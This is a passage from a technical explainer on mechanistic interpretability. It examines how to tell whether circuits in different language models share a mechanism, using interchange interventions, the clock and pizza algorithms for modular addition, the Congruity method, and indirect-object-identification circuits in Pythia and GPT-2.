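| Same roles | Both have heads that copy names and heads that steer these away from the repeated name | A role that nothing fills in one circuit, or a head with the right attention pattern but the wrong effect |
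| Same connections between roles | In both, the signal about the repeated name reaches the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name-movers | A connection that matters in one model but has no effect in the other when patched |
| Same intermediate variables under intervention | Both work out which name is repeated and use this to choose the answer | Changing this variable alters the answer as predicted in only one model |

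Matching outputs are weak evidence that two circuits use the same mechanism, because different procedures can give the same answers. The three-edge IOI circuit in the previous section was right 86.7% of the time, probably by a method that the intact model doesn't use. Checking that the circuits' components play the same roles rules out some of these cases, and Tigges and colleagues compared Pythia models largely on this basis. But two models could both contain induction heads and name-mover heads and connect them differently.

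The last standard is usually the most demanding because it requires predicting answers that the models never give in normal use. But two models can meet it without meeting the others. For example, one might hold a shared variable in its attention heads and the other in its MLP blocks, so their heads would not have the same roles.

### Swapping one variable between two prompts

The fourth standard comes from causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A simple algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, in which they take a representation the model created for one input and insert it while the model processes another (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*,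 2024). They can use activation patching to do this.

One possible IOI algorithm has a single variable, $X$, which records whether the giver is the first or the second name in the opening clause. If $X$ is "first", the algorithm outputs the second name, and if $X$ is "second", it outputs the first.

- Prompt 1 is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here $X$ is "first" and the answer is "Mary".
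- Prompt 2 is "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". Here $X$ is "second" and the answer is "Alice".

If the algorithm runs on prompt 1 but takes $X$ from prompt 2, it outputs the first name in prompt 1, "John". This answer is wrong for prompt 1 and does not appear in prompt 2, so a model is unlikely to give it by accident. If a model answered "Mary", the swap had no effect, and if it answered "Alice", the swap carried over a name instead of $X$.

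The same swap in a language model takes three steps:

1. Run the model on prompt 2 and store the residual stream vector at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on prompt 1 as far as the same place. Rotate both vectors so that a few coordinates line up with $X$, replace those coordinates with the ones from prompt 2, and rotate the result back.
3. Let the model finish, and check whether it answers "John".

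Repeating this for many pairs of prompts gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree after the swap. In notation adapted from *MIB* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark described earlier, it is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $b$ is the prompt that the model is completing, $c$ is the prompt that supplies the new value, $A$ is the algorithm, $N$ is the network and $\Pi$ is the set of coordinates aligned with $X$.

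To compare Pythia-160M with Pythia-410M, a researcher would make this swap in each. Each model needs its own rotation, because their vectors have 768 and 1,024 numbers, and the swap may also have to be made at a different layer. If both models answer "John" here and give the predicted answers on nearly all other pairs, then both use $X$ in the same way, even if they compute it with different heads. If the larger model keeps answering "Mary", the researcher has ruled out only one location for $X$ and must try other layers and tokens before concluding that the models differ.

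In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Using a rotation of this kind, they got near-perfect IIA in the fully trained 410M model. The algorithm also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small mainly signal which position to avoid. But those heads also signal which name to avoid, so $X$ leaves out some of the information GPT-2 small uses.

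Causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022) tests a hypothesis by making changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as resampling that preserves behaviour. The researcher replaces a component's output with its value on another prompt that is equivalent under the hypothesis. If some heads carry only $X$, their outputs from prompt 2 should work equally well in any other prompt where the giver is the second name. A drop in performance would mean that those heads also carry other information that the model uses.

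### Alignments that can fit any algorithm

In a method called distributed alignment search, gradient descent adjusts the rotation used in an interchange intervention until the model's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. A good match might therefore come from the trained rotation rather than from the model.

The problem is worse if the alignment can be any reversible function instead of a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. One assumption is that no two prompts produce the same hidden vector, so a sufficiently flexible function can identify the prompt from its vector, compute $X$ itself and supply whatever vector makes the network give the predicted answer.

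They also showed that such functions can be learned. They replaced the rotation with a small eight-layer reversible neural network, which reached nearly perfect IIA on Pythia-410M at every stage of training, including before training began, even though the model only starts to learn IOI at around step 3,000. The method also aligned the algorithm with the 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task. By this test, an untrained model and a trained one would share an IOI mechanism.

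In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, however, an algorithm that only stored the first input fit poorly, staying at about 50% IIA with every kind of alignment. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network.

One reply to the objection is to allow only rotations. On IOI, the IIA from rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only after full training. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but have no formal justification for it. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task. Evidence is also growing that models store some information in ways a rotation cannot isolate.

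Testing on new material is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible alignment failed, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. MIB's hidden IOI test set also contains names and objects that are not in the public data. MIB also discards prompt pairs if the model gets either one wrong without any swap, which would leave almost nothing to test in an untrained model. Flexible alignments can still be useful, since Arad and colleagues report that nonlinear methods substantially improved scores on MIB's task of locating variables.

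A comparison between model sizes should therefore use the same type of alignment for both models, test it on new names and include untrained copies as controls. Even then, a good alignment does not prove that the model uses the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found networks that aligned perfectly with two different algorithms for XOR. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) also treats alignment as necessary but not sufficient. It proposes a test, Congruity, that compares two models without specifying an algorithm.

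### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond:

- functional: the components do the same job, so that removing them has similar effects
- developmental: they appear at similar points in training
- positional: they occupy the same layer, or the same fraction of the model's depth
- relational: they interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with previous-token heads
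- configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights, or have a similar geometry.

Trott considers functional correspondence the only kind that is strictly necessary. The other kinds can strengthen a claim that two circuits are the same mechanism, or show where two models with the same function differ.

To try out the framework, Trott examined when and where previous-token heads form in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Trott used sentences from ten English stories to test nine versions of each size, which differed in their random seed, at 16 stages of training. Each head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the preceding token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first.

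The highest score in each model rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The curves of this score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

Position varied much more. In the six-layer 14M model, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, these heads showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers.

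The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be strongly correlated. The shared starting point is better evidence. Larger models may have higher peaks partly because the maximum is taken over more heads (384 in Pythia-410M, compared with 24 in Pythia-14M). In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott stresses that the test measured only where heads attend, and that establishing their function would take a causal intervention. The experiment therefore shows that similar attention patterns arise at similar times, but it doesn't fully meet even the standard of matching roles.

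### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks trained on modular addition are the best-known case in which the same behaviour may come from different algorithms. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks they focused on represented the numbers as points on circles, with the number $a$ at angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$.

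The clock algorithm adds the two angles to get the answer. The pizza algorithm averages the two points and finds which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. On a circle of 12 numbers instead of 59, the pairs (1, 3), (12, 4) and (6, 10) all have the answer 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2 and the midpoint of the third lies towards 8, directly opposite, so all three midpoints are on the same line through the centre. The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, the midpoints of (1, 7) and (2, 8) are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10.

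The algorithms give different logits for a candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both formulas are highest at the correct answer, but the extra factor in the pizza formula makes the logit small when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They also compared the slopes of the logits with respect to the two inputs. The slopes should match in the pizza algorithm, which averages the inputs, but generally not in the clock algorithm, which multiplies them.

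| Measure | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two slopes | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Independence of the correct logit from $a-b$ (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The network with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, appeared to use the pizza algorithm. On each of its main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle covers pairs that the others get wrong. The network with ordinary learned attention appeared to use the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design can lead to qualitatively different algorithms.

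Two later papers, by overlapping groups of researchers, disagree. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas follow the same template. Each group of neurons with the same $k$ narrows the answer down to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and the network combines the groups to find the answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The algorithms are the same at this level, but McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry out the template.

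Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock circuit does not arise naturally. They examined the inputs to all the first-layer neurons with the same $k$ together, including in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock and pizza networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, which is what adding the two input points produces. A clock would produce a circle. Across hundreds of trained networks, the pairs of numbers that activated neurons most were also almost indistinguishable between the two designs.

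Their method can detect a difference when there is one. A network that received the two input vectors side by side, instead of added together, formed a four-dimensional doughnut shape. (They count this as the same family too, because flattening the doughnut in a particular way gives the disc.)

This is good evidence against the clock account, since the angle of $a+b$, the variable the attention layer was supposed to pass on, doesn't appear where it should. But the evidence is geometric and doesn't come from swapping variables. The networks still differ on the measures in the table, so the disagreement is also partly about how large a difference has to be to count as a different algorithm.

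*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the mechanism in more detail. It points out that Zhong and colleagues established what the MLP layer of a pizza network computes by listing its outputs for every input, which left open how the neurons compute it. The paper explains this computation as a form of numerical integration.

### One algorithm with many versions

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a broader family of tasks called group composition. A group is a set of operations that you can combine, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two operations, $a$ and $b$, and has to name the single operation that has the same effect as both together. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network represents each operation as a matrix $\rho$, multiplies the matrices and scores each candidate $c$ by

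$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is twice the clock formula.

A group usually has several families of matrices, called representations, that a network can use. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished two hypotheses. Under strong universality, similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. The researchers trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. All the networks were consistent with the general algorithm, but the number and choice of representations varied even between seeds, which supports only weak universality.

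Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed that the same kind of network uses a different algorithm, based on cosets, which are a type of subset of the group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two accounts describe different properties of the same neurons. Their fuller account also explains why networks learn one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The smallest complete circuit for the common one needs 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the rare one.

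Wu and colleagues also found that the interventions Stander and colleagues had used as evidence for the coset explanation gave similar results on a network for which that explanation could not be true. They therefore adopted a stricter test, in which an explanation has to yield a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy in less time than it would take to check every input.

They applied this test to 100 networks trained on reorderings of five objects. A proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and was three times as fast as checking every input. For about half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of these differed from the explanation in identifiable ways. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network, possibly because its conversion into a proof was too pessimistic. All 100 networks had the properties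 that both earlier accounts describe, so they look alike at that level, but only about half clearly match the more detailed mechanism.

### Matching a small circuit to a larger one

Whether two circuits are the same depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva include a chosen level in their definition of equivalence because they found that a definition without one has absurd consequences. *Causal Abstraction* lists three operations for simplifying a detailed description: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

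Suppose a small model performs IOI with one name-mover head and a large model uses ten. To compare them, a researcher could merge the ten heads into one unit, leave out the parts that only detect that a name comes next, and treat all prompts in which the first name repeats as having the same value of $X$. At this level, the two circuits are the same mechanism if their units connect in the same order and swapping $X$ gives the predicted answers in both models, though they still differ at the level of single heads.

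The claim would fail if the large model had a second route to the answer that did not use $X$. Swapping $X$ would then change its answer less often than in the small model, and the small circuit would explain only part of the large model's circuit. Backup heads create a milder mismatch, because a small circuit without them might predict the large model's normal behaviour but not its behaviour after an ablation.

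Two circuits are easier to match under a coarser description, but the match is less informative. At the coarsest level, any two models that get IOI right have the same mechanism, while at the finest level even two copies of one model trained from different seeds have different ones. The right level depends on what the researcher wants to predict. A researcher who knows only that both models use $X$ can predict how the large model will respond when $X$ changes, but doesn't know which of the large model's heads to remove.

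## Testing whether two models share a mechanism without describing it

An interchange intervention requires a candidate algorithm, and for many tasks nobody knows what algorithm to propose. Sun and Toneva developed a way to compare two models' mechanisms without describing either one. If the method works, researchers could show that a small model and a large one share a mechanism, study the small one in detail and apply the findings to the large one.

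### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva use "interpretation" to mean a high-level description of a mechanism, and "implementation" to mean any network that carries it out. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

For IOI, one interpretation might be "find the position of the repeated name and output the name in the other position". Another might be "find the position of the unrepeated name and output the name there". Any network that implements one also implements the other, because each position determines the other. "Find which name is repeated and output the other name" is not equivalent to them, because a network could represent the position without representing the name.

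Sun and Toneva compare whole sets of implementations because, as Méloux and colleagues found, one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation can have many circuits. To measure how far apart two interpretations are, they find the gap between each implementation in either set and the nearest one in the other set, then take the largest gap.

Whether two interpretations are equivalent also depends on the level of description, which researchers set in practice by deciding which changes to a model leave its algorithm intact.

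### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva's algorithm, Congruity, works with a sample. Each round has four steps:

1. Make a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task. The variant should still implement the same interpretation, because the model doesn't use those components for the task.
2. Run the models and their variants on the same prompts and record their hidden vectors.
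3. Check whether model 1 is closer to its own variant than to model 2. If it is, add 1 to a running total, $s$.
4. Do the same for model 2.

The distance between two models depends on how well a linear map can turn one model's vectors into the other's:

$$d(H_1, H_2) = \max\Big(\min_A \lVert A H_1 - H_2 \rVert,\ \min_B \lVert H_1 - B H_2 \rVert\Big)$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ contain the models' hidden vectors, and $A$ and $B$ are linear maps that never make a vector longer. If one model's vectors are a rotated copy of the other's, the distance is zero. The models can have different widths.

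After $n$ rounds, $s$ lies between 0 and $2n$, and the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If both models have the same interpretation, model 2 is in effect another implementation of model 1's interpretation, so each model should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. This puts $s$ near $n$ and the score near 1. If the interpretations differ, each model should nearly always be closer to its own variant, which puts $s$ near $2n$ and the score near 0. The table shows invented results for ten rounds.

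| Pair | Model 1 closer to its own variant | Model 2 closer to its own variant | $s$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 11 | 0.9 |
| Non-matching | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 19 | 0.1 |
| Lopsided | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

The lopsided pair gets a perfect score even though the comparisons are predictable. This could happen if altering unused components affects one model much more than the other. Suppose a small model is 2 away from its variants, a large model is 10 away from its own, and the two models are 5 apart. The small model is always closer to its own variant, while the large model is always closer to the small model. These two results cancel out in the score, so a comparison between model sizes should report them separately.

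A high score means only that the distances did not distinguish the models. If the distances were pure noise, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way, and every pair of models would score about 1. Sun and Toneva's significance test has the same weakness. Its null hypothesis is that the models have different interpretations, and a distance that measured nothing would lead them to reject it.

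### Calibration on hand-written algorithms

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformers.

Four of the algorithms sort the list and then check it in different ways. For example, one checks that odd and even numbers alternate, and another checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal. The other two algorithms look for repeated numbers. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, which turns 1, 2, 2 into 0, 1, 1. The repeated 1 shows that the original list had a repeat.

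They then trained 100 networks for each algorithm, with two to six layers and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. Training rewarded each network for responding to swaps of intermediate variables as its algorithm would. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished the algorithms.

Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two, which Sun and Toneva call counting-based. They suggest that congruity can therefore measure partial similarity as well as exact matches. If the 0.43 includes comparisons of each algorithm with itself, and those score close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms is only about 0.24.

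This is good evidence that Congruity can distinguish between algorithms that networks learn in training. The networks all had the same task and vocabulary, so sharing these was not enough to produce a high score.

### GPT-2 and Pythia on IOI

The next test used language models that had already been studied on IOI. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, had found the GPT-2 small circuit in GPT-2 medium as well, and Tigges and colleagues had found a consistent circuit across Pythia models. Sun and Toneva took these studies to show that each family has its own version of the mechanism, and asked whether Congruity would separate the two families.

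They made ten variants of each model by patching heads outside its IOI circuit with values from a prompt in which the two names were swapped. They then compared the models' vectors on 200 IOI sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. They concluded that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on IOI, so interpreting the smaller one would have been enough.

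Pythia-160M had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that these models' name-mover heads might have similar representations, but they did not test this. The GPT-2 average is less informative than it looks, because the family has two models and therefore only one pair of different models.

The calibration doesn't carry over directly to this test because the variants were made differently. In the first experiment, a network's variants were separately trained networks, often with a different number of layers, while in the IOI experiment they were the same model with some heads patched. A model should usually be closer to a lightly altered copy of itself than to any other model, even one that uses the same algorithm. That would make every score low, so the high scores within families are surprising. The patches might change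 the vectors a lot, or the results might be lopsided, and the averages don't distinguish these explanations.

Another concern is that with only 200 sentences, an unrestricted linear map could usually fit any two models perfectly, because even the smallest of these models has vectors of 768 numbers. The scores therefore depend on how tightly the researcher restricts the map, or on whether the researcher tests it on sentences that weren't used to fit it.

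### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva also present three theoretical results, which they say give necessary and sufficient conditions for equivalence. The results assume that the two models have similar outputs on the task. They also assume that, at every layer, one linear map can approximately recover the output from the hidden vector and another can recover the hidden vector from the output.

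Under one theorem, similar representations imply similar interpretations. The bound grows with the largest distance between implementations of the same interpretation, so the guarantee is useful only if those implementations are close to one another. The theorem also requires that the representations reveal whatever the distance between implementations measures, and that the first model's architecture can implement the second model's interpretation.

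The assumption about linear maps makes this theorem less informative. If every hidden vector is nearly a linear function of the output, it contains little information beyond what is in the output. Two models with the same outputs then have similar representations even if they use different algorithms.

Another theorem is meant to show the converse, that models with equivalent interpretations must have similar representations. It gives a lower bound on the distance between two interpretations, based on how different the representations are. But a lemma in the paper's appendix limits how different the representations can be under the same assumptions, and within that limit the bound is never above zero. Since a distance can't be negative anyway, the theorem doesn't rule anything out.

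The last theorem, on Congruity itself, is meant to show that a model will usually be closer to its own variant when the interpretations are far apart and each one's implementations are close together. The theorem is wrong as written, because it implies that a model is always closer to its own variant, even when both models have the same interpretation and this should happen only half the time. The proof works with the added condition that the two interpretations are further apart than the most dissimilar implementations of one interpretation. The corrected theorem explains why different interpretations can produce a low score, but not what a high score means, so the case for Congruity rests mainly on the experiments.

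### Shared training as another explanation

The models within each family share more than their IOI mechanism. All the Pythia models learned from the same data and have the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and a similar design. GPT-2 differs from Pythia in all three. The scores of 0.73, 0.92 and 0.13 could reflect these differences even if every model used the same algorithm.

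Other research makes this plausible. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models trained on the same data build their representations from the same basic features, whatever their size, and that a linear map plus a constant shift can therefore translate between their representations. The paper tested such maps on steering vectors, which are directions in a model's hidden space associated with particular behaviours. It found strong evidence that these vectors can keep their effects when translated from a small model to a large one.

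Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the same kind of map to transfer sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes. Starting from a small model's autoencoder could halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model. Neither result is specific to one task, so two models' vectors could match closely on IOI sentences because the models represent text in general in similar ways.

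Sun and Toneva's remaining experiment is partial evidence against this explanation. It compares two tasks within GPT-2, labeling words by part of speech and predicting the next token in ordinary web text. The average congruity between the tasks was 0.48. It was about the same when the next token was an article or a preposition, but significantly higher when it was a closing bracket, a closing quotation mark or sentence-ending punctuation. Differences in training can't explain this variation, because there is only one model. But the average of 0.48 is higher than the 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, so it is hard to know what an intermediate score means.

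### The circuits behind the reference answers

The IOI test also depends on whether earlier circuit studies support a split between model families, and they support it only weakly. Tigges and colleagues describe the same three steps in Pythia that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The main difference is that some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, while the corresponding heads in Pythia lower the logit of the wrong one. Merullo and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 medium that also lowers the wrong name's logit, so in this respect GPT-2 medium is closer to Pythia than to GPT-2 small.

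Congruity should separate GPT-2 small from all the other models if it is sensitive to this difference, and give every pair a high score if it is not. It did neither, and the way it split the models matches their training better than it matches these findings. Within Pythia, the 160M circuit also lacks the duplicate-token heads that the larger models use, so the claim that Pythia-160M is equivalent to Pythia-2.8B holds only at a level of description that leaves out those heads.

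Making the variants requires circuit information too. Sun and Toneva point out that a researcher doesn't need a minimal circuit, only a list of components that don't matter, and that patching can identify these with little computation. But components that look unimportant individually can matter together, as with the roughly twenty heads that Gao and Gao found sharing one job. Altering many of them at once could change the algorithm the variant is supposed to preserve. Researchers would still have to search the large model for unimportant components, so Congruity could save them the work of interpreting that model's circuit but not all the work of locating it.

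### Controls that would separate the explanations

Several comparisons would give different results depending on whether Congruity responds to the algorithm or to shared training.

| Comparison | If the score reflects the algorithm | If the score reflects shared training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-70M, which never learns IOI | Low | High |
| Two models with the same data, tokeniser and design, trained to use different algorithms | Low | High |
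| Two models from different families that respond alike when researchers swap intermediate variables | High | Low |
| Two Pythia models on a task that they are known to perform differently | Low | High |

The comparison with Pythia-70M would be the easiest, because the model already exists. Training language models to use chosen algorithms would take more work, but Sun and Toneva have already done this with small networks. Another option would be to make variants by patching random heads, including some in the circuit. If the scores stayed the same, knowing the circuit would have contributed nothing to the result.

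Sun and Toneva do not report any of these controls for language models. For now, the best reason to think that Pythia-160M can stand in for Pythia-2.8B on IOI is that Tigges and colleagues analysed the circuits of both.

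## The same task's circuit in smaller and larger models

Congruity could not distinguish a shared mechanism from shared training, so the case that circuits recur across model sizes depends on studies of the circuits themselves. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues analysed circuits in the Pythia models for four tasks: IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

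One study measured performance in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those up to 2.8 billion. At each stage of training, it ranked the edges with EAP-IG and used a binary search to find the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept 80% of the model's performance. These circuits are only quasi-minimal, so they may contain many unnecessary edges.

By the end of training, every model except Pythia-70M performed about equally well on each task. The models also learned each task after a similar amount of text, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as Pythia-160M.

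The attention heads behind these abilities appeared on a similar schedule. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name-movers formed between 2 and 8 billion. But all Pythia models learn from the same data, so the shared schedule may depend on how often that data requires each skill. Tigges and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that models learn the most frequently used skills first.

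### The IOI algorithm in Pythia

To test whether the IOI algorithm itself recurs, Tigges and colleagues divided it into three steps. For each step, they used path patching to measure how much of the effect came from heads with the expected role.

| Step | Heads that count | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the logits of the names | Name-movers, and copy-suppression heads that lower the repeated name | All heads' direct effects on the logit difference | Above 70% |
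| Steer the name-movers | S-inhibition heads | All heads' effects on the name-movers | Generally above 50% |
| Detect the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | All heads' effects on the S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

Suppose name-movers and copy-suppression heads change the logit difference by a total of 3.0, ignoring signs, and all other heads change it by 1.0. The score for the first step is then 3.0 / 4.0, or 75%. If a larger model used another kind of head to choose the name, this score would fall.

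The scores stayed high in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and were stable over training once the circuit had formed. The main exception was Pythia-160M, which had no duplicate-token heads and detected the repeated name with induction heads alone. Pythia-70M never learned the task, so it had no IOI mechanism to compare.

This is good evidence that the roles recur, and partial evidence that the connections between them do. The first two steps provide the stronger evidence. For example, a head counted as an S-inhibition head only if removing its positional signal lowered the logit difference and shifted the name-movers' attention from the right name to the repeated one. The third step had a looser test, since a head only needed an above-average score for induction or duplicate-token behaviour. A score of 50% also means that unclassified heads account for half of the effect,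 and the scores ignore the MLP blocks.

Individual heads were much less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance did not fall. The head that fills a role can therefore change during training even when model size is fixed.

There is less evidence for the other three tasks. Tigges and colleagues checked the greater-than circuit only briefly. For pronouns and subject–verb agreement, they confirmed that MLP blocks do most of the computation, as earlier studies had found in other models. But two models can both rely on MLP blocks and still compute the answer differently.

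### Larger models have more components to count

Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.9 for greater-than. If these figures cover all six Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, only the greater-than correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.81. The averages also include early stages of training, when the models could not yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little.

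Even a perfect correlation between circuit size and parameter count would not show that larger models use a greater share of their components. In order of size, the six models have a total of 54, 156, 408, 144, 408 and 1,056 attention heads and MLP blocks. These totals have a correlation of 0.90 with parameter count, so a search that kept 10% of the components in every model would also produce a correlation of 0.90.

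A larger model's circuit can have more edges but make up a smaller share of the model. In the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found with ACDC, the proportion of edges kept fell from 29–32% in Pythia-70M to 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4B, while the number of edges rose from about 400 to between 2,000 and 2,600. The larger model's circuits also matched the full model less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.51 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 for the smaller model's, so a closer match would probably have needed more edges.

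### How much heads differ between training runs

Two models of different sizes also start from different random weights. To interpret a difference between their circuits, a researcher needs to know how much the circuits of two models of the same size differ when only the starting weights change.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this for 26 small GPT-style designs. They trained each design with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each version of the 12-layer GPT-2 small five times. They then compared heads by their attention patterns on a fixed set of prompts. For a head $h$ in one run, they found the most similar head $h'$ in the same layer of every other run and averaged the results:

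$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \max_{h'}\, \bar{s}_n(h, h')$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $\bar{s}_n(h,h')$ is the average cosine similarity between the two heads' attention patterns, which is 1 when the patterns are identical. If a head's best matches in three other runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its stability is 0.7.

Attention heads were least stable in the middle layers. In one eight-layer design, their stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The drop was larger in models with more layers and on longer prompts. Training with AdamW made heads in the deeper models more stable and barely changed how well the models predicted text. AdamW is a version of the standard optimiser that handles weight decay (a penalty on large weights) separately. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it.

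Part of the dip may come from the matching procedure. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, so almost any of them will have a close match in another run. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive, so they are harder to match. The scores also describe where heads attend, not what they output, and a head could perform the same function with a somewhat different attention pattern. Trott had likewise found that the random seed affected which layer of Pythia-14M contained the strongest previous-token heads.

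The middle layers matter for IOI because the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium are in layers 12 and 13 of 24. Suppose a researcher matched these heads to heads in GPT-2 small and got a similarity of 0.65. That would look like a large difference between sizes if the expected value were 1, but a small one if two training runs of GPT-2 small only reached 0.70. The studies of recurrence in this section do not report a baseline similarity between training runs of the same model for their circuits. Bali and colleagues report one for attention patterns in general, but only for models up to the size of GPT-2 small. Their results are a reason to compare the roles heads play in each size rather than expect individual heads to match.

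### IOI in GPT-2 small and medium

Merullo and colleagues repeated the path-patching analysis of IOI in GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They found the same sequence of roles, from duplicate-token and induction heads through S-inhibition heads to name-movers.

The negative name-mover does a different job in GPT-2 medium than in the small model. The one active head of this type in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit, rather than that of the right name. It has the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head, and that effect helps performance, whereas the small model's negative name-movers hurt it. The heads that steer 19.1 are also mostly different from those that steer the name-movers.

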